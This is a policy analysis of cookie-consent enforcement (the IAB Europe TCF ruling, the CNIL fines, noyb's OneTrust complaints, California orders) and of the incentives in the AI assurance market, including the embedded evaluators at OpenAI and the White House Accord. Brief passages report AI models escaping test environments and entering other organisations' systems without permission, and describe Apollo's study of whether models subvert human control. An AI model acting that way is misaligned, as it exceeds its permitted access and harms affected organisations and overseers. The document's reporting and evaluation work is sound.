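The court upheld findings of serious breaches, as Amnesty International says, but Hogan Lovells points out that they concerned earlier versions of the TCF. The court did not examine version 2.2, which companies had to adopt by November 2023. IAB Europe's liability is limited, as it says, but that does not make consent collected through the TCF lawful.

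The dispute is now about the remedy. The Belgian authority approved IAB Europe's plan in January 2023, before the Court of Justice ruled. On 7 January 2026 the Market Court annulled that approval, and IAB Europe (2026) welcomed the judgment as a chance for a "reset". The authority must give IAB Europe a chance to respond, then reconsider the plan based on the narrower view of IAB Europe's responsibility. The judgment leaves the fine and the 2025 findings in place.

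The legal reasoning matters more than the fine, which equaled only about seven weeks of the TCF's fees at 2025 membership. Hogan Lovells notes that the court treated IAB Europe's power to suspend companies as evidence that it controlled the processing. It would still be risky for a standards body to enforce less in order to avoid liability, because failing to verify consent signals was one of the breaches.

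Pressure from the case also seems to have improved the standard. IAB Europe introduced version 2.2 even though the authority had agreed to suspend the plan's deadline. The new version stopped firms from claiming a legitimate interest in profiling people or personalising advertisements, replaced legal descriptions of the purposes with plainer ones, and made withdrawal easier. Hundreds of companies had to adopt these changes at once, which a regulator working through publishers one at a time could hardly have achieved. This is the best argument for having a common standard.

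### Could someone else carry the choice?

The TCF gives its members a signal that all of them can read, which is what they needed from one another. Visitors needed refusing to be as easy as accepting, but they were not members, and the checklist does not require it. Any certificate, including one for an AI system, covers only what the standard's writers decided to test. Two European proposals try to address this problem by taking the visitor's choice out of the publisher's banner.

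Germany recognises independent services that store a person's choices and communicate them to websites. Section 26 of the TDDDG, its law on privacy in digital services, bars such a service from having an economic interest of its own in people's consent or in the data it manages, and requires it to be independent of companies that could have such an interest. The federal data protection commissioner recognises these services under a regulation in force since 1 April 2025, and recognised the first, Consenter, that October.

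These conditions would exclude many of the conflicts found among CMPs, especially ownership by an advertising company. But the regulation lets websites decide whether to work with a recognised service. A publisher that earns more when visitors accept tracking has little reason to do so, and people have little reason to use a service that few websites accept. The independence rule also leaves open who will pay for a service that is not allowed to profit from consent.

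Article 88b of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 would have let people set their consent choice once in a browser and required most websites to respect it, with an exemption for media services. EU governments removed the article from their position on 18 June 2026, a change that PPC Land linked to lobbying by Google. The idea could still return in negotiations with the European Parliament.

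A browser signal would end the repeated questions in Woods and Böhme's model, and publishers could no longer hide the reject button. It would also give great influence to whoever sets the browser's default, and Google makes the most popular browser. The signal would work only if websites obeyed it. Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that tells sites not to sell or share a person's data, already has legal force in California. PPC Land reports that in March 2026 the privacy company webXray tested it on 7,634 sites that each used one of eleven CMPs certified by Google. All eleven failed to block Google's cookies after the browser sent the opt-out.

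## What made consent banners improve?

The clearest improvement is the spread of reject buttons. Dimova and colleagues followed 2,479 European sites that had a banner continuously from 2018 to 2024, and the share offering both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. The share rose fastest in 2022 and in the nine months to September 2024.

Other parts of consent improved much less. In the large 2024 crawl, most sites with a reject button still set tracking cookies after a refusal, and withdrawing consent remains difficult. Some publishers also began using cookie paywalls, which make visitors choose between accepting tracking and paying. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) found paywalls on 6.3% of EU sites, while the first study of them, in 2022, found them on 0.7% of 2,800 sites. The samples differ, so the true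 growth could be smaller or larger.

### Did guidance work by itself?

France offers the best test, because its data protection regulator, CNIL, issued guidance first and later imposed large fines for missing reject buttons. The guidance, published on 1 October 2020, rested on the principle that refusing must be as easy as accepting. CNIL (2020) recommended both a "refuse all" and an "accept all" button, and suggested that sites remember refusals for a time instead of asking again. Companies had until 31 March 2021 to adapt.

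Dimova and colleagues saw no jump in French reject options after the recommendation or after the deadline. They date the recommendation to January 2020, months before CNIL published the final version, but the deadline is the better test anyway because companies had little reason to hurry before it. More seriously, they also counted reject options behind a settings menu, so they would have missed the change at any site that moved an existing option to the first screen, which is what CNIL wanted.

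Guidance looks more effective than bringing cases in a comparison of 23 countries. The share of banners with a reject option correlated at 0.62 with whether the regulator had published guidance, and at 0.42 with its number of cookie cases. In September 2024 the share averaged 38% in the twelve countries with dated guidance and 24% in the ten with none.

But regulators may be more likely to publish guidance in countries where people already care about privacy. Several also published theirs only in 2022 or 2023, after part of the rise had already happened. Slovakia reached 43% with no guidance and no recorded cases. Denmark had the highest share, 61%, after publishing guidance in 2020 and pursuing 15 cases without a recorded fine.

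### The French fines

After the deadline, CNIL checked 125 websites online and ordered 94 companies to comply, closing each case once the company had corrected its site. It took the largest companies straight to penalty proceedings. CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) reports eight cookie penalties between 2020 and 2022, totalling €421 million, including €250 million for Google, €60 million for Facebook and €35 million for Amazon. The decisions against Google and Facebook on 31 December 2021 concerned banners that had no reject button on the same screen as "Accept".

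French sites then changed quickly. Dimova and colleagues report that 16% more sites had a reject option in March 2022, and a further 22% by September. They do not make clear what these are percentages of, and only 81 French sites in their sample had a banner throughout. The timing is therefore better evidence than the exact figures. The second rise followed Google's announcement on 21 April that it would redesign its banner. Some publishers may have feared a fine, and others may have copied Google.

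The fines also affected banners in other countries. Google changed its banner across the EU, and Meta, Facebook's owner, made similar changes outside France. This may be one reason the regressions in the 2025 banner count found no effect from fines. If a French fine also improves banners in Poland, comparing the two countries understates the fine's effect.

CNIL also monitored the 1,000 most popular sites in France between January 2021 and August 2022. The share that set more than six third-party cookies before the visitor made a choice fell from 24% to 12%, and the share that set none rose from 20% to 29%. So the changes went beyond the look of the banner. But CNIL was evaluating its own work without a comparison group, and browsers were restricting third-party cookies in the same period.

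Large fines did not end cookie violations, even by companies that had already paid them. CNIL's *Cookies and tracking devices* records another fine of €325 million for Google in September 2025, along with one of €150 million for the clothing retailer SHEIN.

### How noyb used one vendor's settings

In 2021 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna chaired by Max Schrems, tried to enforce the law on a scale regulators had not attempted. Its software surveyed 3,672 websites that used OneTrust's CMP and appeared to break the GDPR. The software drafted complaints against the most visited ones, and noyb's lawyers reviewed the drafts. According to Linklaters' *EU non compliant cookie banner you might be Schrems next target*, noyb emailed each draft to the company running the site, gave it a month to change the banner, and invited it to report the correction on a special website.

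Because the sites all used OneTrust, noyb needed only one program to read the settings on thousands of them and one step-by-step guide to show every recipient which settings to change. Its software could not yet detect other CMPs, such as Cookiebot and Usercentrics.

The first round went to 516 companies on 31 May 2021. noyb (2021) reports that they corrected 42% of the violations within 30 days, but were much readier to fix some faults than others:

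| Fault | Share of companies that fixed it |
|---|---|
| Pre-ticked boxes | 68% |
| Misleading button colours | 46% |
| No reject option | 42% |
| Claiming a legitimate interest in tracking | 22% |
| No easy way to withdraw consent | 18% |

This order may partly reflect how much consent publishers stood to lose from each change. Few visitors open the settings screen where many pre-ticked boxes appear, so removing the boxes loses little consent. But a prominent withdrawal button prompts people to withdraw consent they have already given.

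Only 18% of the companies fixed every violation. noyb filed formal complaints against the other 422 and also pursued larger sites with custom banners, including Amazon, Google and Facebook. noyb's *More Cookie Banners to go* (2022) reports 456 complaints in the first round and announces a second round of 270 draft complaints, with 60 days to comply. Companies in the second round fixed only 24% of violations, and noyb's *Final round of "One Trust" cookie banners* reports another 226 complaints. The two rounds total 682 complaints, although noyb later gave a total of more than 700.

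noyb described the companies left in the second round as hopeless cases. This is plausible, because it had rescanned the sites before choosing whom to contact, and many of the more willing publishers had already changed their banners.

Many sites improved their consent banners even though noyb never contacted them. noyb's *Where did all the "reject" buttons come from?!* (2022) reports a repeat scan from October 2022, which found that 56% of 1,631 sites had improved over the previous 18 months. Of the 1,148 sites that had received no draft complaint, 543 (47%) had improved. The totals imply that about 77% of the 483 contacted sites had improved.

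The 30-point gap suggests that a direct warning helped, but noyb had contacted the most visited sites, which may have been more likely to change anyway. More than half of the original 3,672 sites had also dropped out of the comparison, some because they had changed CMP. Sites could count as improved without meeting all of noyb's criteria, and only 78 of the uncontacted sites (7%) met them all.

The uncontacted sites may have changed because they feared a complaint, because of the French fines, or because of OneTrust. According to noyb, OneTrust alerted its customers and made its standard settings more compliant. *August Cookie Complaints From Noyb* (Rege, 2022), a post on OneTrust's blog, offered customers a guide to configuring their banners. Dimova and colleagues found that the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. It then barely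 rose, reaching 49% by September 2024.

All this happened before regulators had decided any of the cases, and in October 2022 noyb was still waiting for the first decisions on complaints from August 2021. Some companies had told noyb that they wanted a clear ruling before complying, or worried that competitors who didn't comply would gain an advantage. German companies could also dismiss French guidance as applying only in France. The threat of enforcement was enough for many publishers, but it probably weakens if years pass without a decision.

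### California rejects the vendor excuse

Californian law lets companies track visitors until they object, so the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, or CalPrivacy), mostly examines whether opting out works. Its March 2025 order against the carmaker Honda concerned a cookie tool from OneTrust. Visitors had to switch off advertising cookies and then press a second button to confirm, but could switch them back on with one click. CPPA's *In the Matter of American Honda Motor Co., Inc* (2025) explains that state rules forbid making the more private choice longer or harder than the less private one. The rules specifically prohibit banners that offer only "Accept All" and "Preferences", which is the most common fault in Europe.

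The findings name OneTrust but do not establish whether OneTrust or Honda chose the two-click design, and the agency fined only Honda. The $632,500 fine included $382,500 for mishandling 153 people's privacy requests, at $2,500 each, and $250,000 for the remaining violations. A lawyer at Kelley Drye said in Privacy Daily's *Significant Honda Privacy Settlement Shows CPPA Enforcement Heating Up* (2025) that the message applied well beyond carmakers because so many companies use the same tools.

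The fault at Todd Snyder, the clothing retailer fined that May, was easier to notice. Privacy Daily reports that for 40 days in late 2023, the retailer's consent banner vanished as soon as it appeared, so nobody could use it to opt out. The agency concluded that the company would have known if it had been monitoring its website.

Later fines were mostly larger, although many covered other breaches as well:

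| Company | Order | Fine | Problem with opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayOn Sports | February 2026 | $1.10 million | No effective way to opt out |
| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million | Cookie controls did not work properly |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 | "Decline All" did not stop all sharing |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Site ignored browsers' opt-out signals |

White & Case's *California Privacy Protection Agency issues $1.10 million fine* describes the PlayOn case, which involved sharing data with advertising, social media and analytics companies. The Polaris case shows how easily a company can miss a fault. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) reports that CalPrivacy saw a Meta tracker send personal information at the moment a visitor clicked "Decline All". A test that began after the panel closed would have missed the transmission. Polaris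 settled without admitting liability.

The orders also require companies to check the tools they use. CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) says FedEx must list its trackers and test its opt-outs every quarter, and review each new tracker before adding it. Polaris must scan its trackers quarterly for three years, and an officer or director must certify compliance each year. These duties address a basic weakness in the CMP market, where buyers rarely find out whether the product works. A company that has to test its banner every quarter has more reason to choose a vendor whose product will pass.

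Announcing the Hertz fine, CalPrivacy's acting head of enforcement said that companies cannot "shift responsibility to others". CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) also describes a more unusual penalty for the outdoor retailer Filson. Filson could not afford a multi-million-dollar fine, so it paid $217,987 and had to stop selling device data to ad-tech firms or sharing it with them until it could certify compliance. A company that earns more from tracking loses more under such a ban, so the penalty scales with the size of the business.

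### Has any authority penalised a vendor?

None of the French or Californian penalties described here was for banners a company supplied to other businesses. Google offers publishers a CMP, but the French decision on reject buttons concerned Google's own sites. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists many data brokers and consumer businesses between July 2025 and August 2026, but no recognisable CMP vendor. The nearest case is the Belgian one against IAB Europe, which wrote the industry standard rather than selling banners. These cases are only part of the European and US enforcement record, so another regulator may have penalised a vendor.

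Regulators do have legal grounds to try, because some vendors may be controllers and even processors have their own duties. Dimova and colleagues call for greater legal accountability for CMPs and suggest revisiting when a vendor should count as a joint controller.

### Publishers or vendors?

The main argument for starting with vendors is scale. CNIL's campaign checked 125 sites, whereas Usercentrics alone supplied 19,549 of the banners in the 2025 count. If the 14-point rise among OneTrust's customers applied to all 9,101 of its banners in that count, nearly 1,300 sites would have gained a reject option, compared with the 786 draft complaints noyb sent in its two rounds. OneTrust wasn't responsible for all of the rise, but the comparison shows how much a vendor could add to a campaign the size of noyb's.

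Dimova and colleagues conclude that website owners, rather than CMP vendors, drove the improvement, because reject buttons spread similarly on sites with and without a CMP. They also argue that if vendors had led the change, a large majority of a vendor's customers, perhaps 90%, would have adopted reject buttons. This didn't happen with any major CMP.

That second argument assumes vendors have more control over banners than they do. A new default may reach only new customers if the vendor leaves existing settings alone, and customers can still override it. The similar trends are better evidence, but they also fit a mixed explanation in which enforcement worried publishers, and vendors made it easier for publishers to respond. OneTrust changed its defaults only after noyb had threatened its customers. But the banners of Cookiebot, a large vendor, improved most between June 2020 and December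 2021, before the French decisions on reject buttons.

Defaults may also have contributed to the rise in 2024. Dimova and colleagues suggest European guidelines from October 2023 as a possible cause, but those guidelines dealt with which technologies require consent. Google's requirement that publishers use a certified CMP took effect in January 2024, which fits the timing at least as well. Publishers who installed a new CMP to satisfy Google would have received the CMP's defaults at the time. This explanation is speculative, since Google's scheme did not require a reject button on the first screen.

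Changing a default works best on publishers who never touch the settings. It does little to stop those who deliberately hide the reject button or load trackers that the CMP does not control. If a regulator makes only one vendor remove manipulative options, customers who want those options can switch to another vendor. Regulators therefore need to apply the same rule to all the main vendors at about the same time, and to keep publishers liable for what they change.

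But making vendors liable could entrench the biggest ones. Suppose legal advice and testing for 30 countries cost a vendor €300,000 a year. A vendor with 20,000 customers could recover this by charging each of them €15 a year, while one with 500 customers would have to charge €600. Volunteers who maintain open-source banners have no customers to charge, and might stop. That would be a loss, because the open-source banner tarteaucitron had the second-highest pass rate in the 2025 count.

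The market is already concentrating without such liability. Cookiebot, OneTrust and Google accounted for up to 60% of the CMP sites that Dimova and colleagues found in 2024. With fewer vendors, defaults are easier to inspect, but one bad default affects more people and publishers have fewer alternatives.

Lawmakers could limit the damage by making vendors liable only for what they control, such as their default settings, their own tracking and false promises of compliance. Regulators could also publish a banner design they accept as lawful, which a small vendor could copy without paying for much legal advice. But they would first have to agree on one. Dimova and colleagues quote Italian guidance under which a visitor's first action on a banner must be to give consent and "may never consist in refusing". A vendor could not follow that guidance and also adopt the French recommendation as its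 default across Europe.

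## Who sells AI assurance, who pays and who relies on it?

Some companies that sell consent banners now also sell AI governance software. OneTrust's AI Governance product lists a company's AI systems, prompts staff to assess the risks and matches their answers to laws and standards. Securiti, another vendor of consent tools, sells a similar product. TrustArc, one of the five vendors in the 2020 UK count, sells a "Responsible AI" certification under its TRUSTe brand.

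Consent-management vendors have an easy way into the AI assurance market. A company's privacy team often takes on AI compliance as well, so the vendor of its consent banner already knows the likely buyer. The AI products may be better than the banners were, but buyers will probably find them just as hard to judge.

### The sellers

Compliance software is only one part of AI assurance. The usual arrangements differ a lot between types of seller:

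| Seller | Who chooses it? | Who pays? | What can it see? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance-software vendor | The company using the software | The same company | What staff enter or connect | The company, and anyone it decides to show |
| Accounting or security-audit firm | The assessed company | The assessed company | Records, staff and controls within an agreed scope | The company, and often its customers in confidence |
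| Certification body | The assessed company | The assessed company | Mainly policies, records and interviews | Anyone can see the certificate, but rarely the full report |
| Specialist AI auditor | Usually the assessed company | Usually the assessed company | Test data, and sometimes the system itself | The company, and sometimes the public in summary |
| Non-profit evaluator | The developer and evaluator, by agreement | Mostly donors, though developers may supply computing | Whatever models and records the developer agrees to share | The developer, and usually the public in part |
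| Government institute | The government and developer, by agreement | Taxpayers | Often models before their release | The developer and government, and sometimes the public |

In the first four rows, the assessed company usually chooses the seller and pays for the work. In the last two rows, there is usually no fee, but a developer can still refuse access.

Accounting firms come to AI with experience of checking other companies' controls, and with consulting businesses that help companies build them. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, Duggan (2026), a partner in risk consulting at EY, advises boards on overseeing AI. EY also sells audits and other assurance services. A firm like this could advise one AI company and audit another without much difficulty, but if it did both for the same company, it would be checking its own work.

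Security auditors are moving in the same direction. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, cites a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the company AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's security and related controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1. Desai runs Schellman, a security-assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in demand for it.

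Certification bodies can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Specialist auditors more often test a particular system, and some of their work comes from New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software. Contractors that do other kinds of work also compete for testing work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and leave out things like how often a model writes code with security flaws.

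### Do the non-profit evaluators take developers' money?

METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced models can do, says it takes no funding from the leading AI developers, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers for its evaluations.

Transluce, another non-profit, published unusually detailed terms before starting a six-week pilot inside OpenAI in December 2026. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and a temporary workspace.

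Free computing gives a developer less influence over an evaluator than a fee does, because the evaluator can't use it to pay salaries. But testing a large model may be impossible without it. An evaluator that depends on the developer for computing could run out partway through an investigation, even if the developer never asks it to change a finding.

OpenAI's control over access probably matters more. Transluce's staff will be able to use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one unreleased model. They can read the models' raw written reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and some of OpenAI's private evaluations of deception and similar behaviour. They can ask for more access as they work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each team member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

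Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, within two limits. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee may learn about serious problems that the public does not.

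Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This gives readers a list of what the assessor could not check, which most website owners never had when they bought a consent banner. Readers may still be unable to tell how much those gaps matter.

OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire would place assessors inside the company, as well as Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

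Apollo Research will send six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the main questions: whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can draw out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies and offers its own product, Watcher.

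*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

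METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. It will have access to versions of the model saved during training and to OpenAI's records of suspicious behaviour.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. An assessor might hesitate to embarrass a company that could buy it, but Goodfire's refusal suggests it values its independence.

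The programme is more restricted than OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, after a similar pledge by Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

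OpenAI has also tried to influence the rules for assessment more widely. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle is that developers should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for security flaws that criminals could exploit, but for other findings it could let a developer announce the solution before the public knows about the problem.

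### Who is trusted to do the work?

Existing evaluators face doubts even when developers don't pay them. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives think safety and benchmarking groups are too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics have also objected to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research.

METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, drew some of this criticism. A lead outside investigator is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said he joined only after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

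Some overlap between developers and assessors is hard to avoid in a small field, since people who have built advanced models are often the best at testing them. It would help if assessors disclosed conflicts of interest and waited before assessing a former employer. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

Government institutes avoid some of these problems. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation use public money to test models, often before release. Developers can't cut the institutes' budgets, although politicians can. But the institutes have largely relied on voluntary agreements with developers, so they too have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they test.

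### The White House Accord

A voluntary agreement is also creating demand for private auditors in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. By December, the White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX had acquired.

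The accord has four commitments, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
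2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems they identify.
3. **An outside assessor.** An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

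The mention of hacking came after Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal requirements for now, but it leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law. Trump called it morally binding. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

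It originally had no deadlines either. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
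| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

A company must hire its auditor up to a month before its minimum standards have to exist, which is awkward for the auditor. An auditor that starts early could help make the standards tougher, but would then be judging controls it had helped design. The commitments set no deadline for finishing the audit, so the board committee may hold its first review before the auditor has reported.

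The auditor's job is less clear than it was in September. Under the accord, an outsider assesses whether the company's controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model is continuous technical work, whereas assessing controls could take a few weeks with documents and staff. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for either.

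Desai also points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent checks on the assessors' work. The proposals are sensible, but established firms such as Schellman would meet them more easily than a new non-profit would.

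OpenAI's pilot shows how flexible the third commitment is. According to Mowshowitz, the company presented its four assessors as a way of meeting the accord. Another signatory could instead hire one accounting firm to examine its written procedures. That firm might be better at checking whether staff followed the rules, while METR or Apollo would be more likely to discover that a model could evade them.

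In either case, the company chooses the assessor and presumably pays for the work. Under the four commitments, the findings go to a board committee, but the company does not have to publish them. Customers and the public may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

### When does European law require an outsider?

The EU's AI Act does use outside assessors, but for fewer systems than its long list of "high-risk" uses might suggest. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state authorises to assess whether products meet EU law. Article 43 of the Act sets out when an AI provider needs one:

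| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it? | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, if the provider fully applies recognised European standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, if those standards are missing or the provider does not fully apply them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
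| Other uses on the Act's list, including hiring, credit scoring and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone both, partly because the technical standards were late.

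A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but its maker may assess it without an outside assessor. The maker must still keep technical documents and declare that the program complies, and authorities can investigate later. Consent banners are handled similarly, in that the company judges its own compliance first and a regulator may or may not check.

Where a notified body is compulsory, the provider can generally choose which one to use, and pays its fees. For biometric systems used by police and immigration authorities, however, a public authority acts as the notified body. A notified body has stronger rights than most private auditors. It can examine the data used to train and test the system, and can ask for access to the model if other ways of checking have proved insufficient. It can also refuse or withdraw a certificate.

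Large general-purpose models fall under separate rules. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, developers of the most capable ones should use qualified independent evaluators. A developer can skip this if its model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one, which could matter while there are few of them.

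### What do American states ask for?

Congress has not passed a general AI safety law. Duball describes state legislatures as filling the gap, mainly with narrower rules on chatbots and automated decisions. Some of these laws encourage outside assessment but do not require it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required annual independent audits.

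Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, can give a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including tests that imitate an attacker. The tester can be an employee, so the law creates more demand for testing in general than for independent testing. But it gives companies a reason to look for faults, which website owners rarely had when they bought a consent banner.

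### Britain tries to build a profession

The UK government has focused on the supply of assessors. In 2024 it estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance in Britain, employing about 12,600 people and contributing £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 of these firms specialised in it. The rest had other business, which can make them less dependent on any one AI client but more likely to sell that client other products or services.

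In 2024, the government forecast that the sector could contribute about £6.5 billion by 2035. Its 2025 roadmap gives a potential figure of £18.8 billion if the sector overcomes barriers to growth. Reaching these figures would require growth of about 18% and 30% a year respectively from 2024 to 2035. The higher figure is better read as an ambition than a forecast, particularly as few laws yet require anyone to buy assurance.

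The roadmap proposes a consortium to develop a code of ethics, a skills framework, and guidance on the information assessors need from the companies they assess. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It wants to certify or register assessors first, because the methods are changing too quickly to certify yet.

Professional registration would help buyers avoid incompetent assessors, and the threat of losing it could give an employee a reason to resist an improper request. But it would not change who chooses the assessor or who pays.

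### The customers and insurers who rely on it

A relying party is anyone who acts on an assessment, such as a customer, insurer, regulator or member of the public. Desai argues that executives buying AI products need to know who carried out an assessment, which safeguards it covered and what it left out. Otherwise they may mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

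A large customer, such as a bank that buys AI software from dozens of suppliers, could refuse reports with a narrow scope or name the assessors it trusts. Other buyers may not bother. If a purchasing department only needs a certificate for its files, the supplier can pick the cheapest assessor the department accepts.

Legal claims may make investors and insurers more demanding. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

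An insurer that covers such claims could reward strict assessment through its prices. Suppose it insures an AI company for $5 million, and a strict assessment would lead to changes that cut the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is:

$5 million × (2% − 1%) = $50,000 a year

The insurer could offer a discount of up to $50,000 for the strict assessment and be no worse off. The discount would give an AI company a reason to choose a strict assessor, even though the company would still be paying for the assessment. This works only if the insurer can tell strict assessors from lenient ones, which is difficult without a long record of claims. An insurer that can't tell them apart may charge everyone more, or exclude damage caused by AI from its policies.

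## Do AI assurance firms face the same incentives?

AI assurance firms face mostly the same incentives as consent-management platforms (CMPs). The company under assessment usually pays for the work, outsiders struggle to judge it, and the company often helps define what counts as a pass. One large client can also put more pressure on an AI auditor than any ordinary publisher could put on a CMP.

The best evidence comes from two laws that already make companies buy audits. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Both show what happens when a company has to hire someone to check its algorithms, although neither deals mainly with the most advanced AI models.

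| Incentive in the consent market | Is it present in AI assurance? | Stronger or weaker? |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays | Usually, though some non-profit evaluators take no fee | Stronger for auditors with few clients |
| Poor quality is hard to see | Yes | Stronger, because outsiders often cannot repeat the test |
| Someone other than the vendor is liable | Yes, under New York's law | Similar |
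| The vendor has other business at stake | Often, mainly consulting | Unclear, with little direct evidence |
| Regulated companies shape the standard | Yes | Stronger, because the criteria are less settled |

### Who pays, and who can hide the result?

New York's law took effect in July 2023. It applies to employers whose software substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Every year, the employer must hire an independent auditor to test the software for racial and sex bias, then post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the software.

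The main statistic is the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law requires employers to report the ratio but does not require any particular result.

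In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to candidates, much as a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both.

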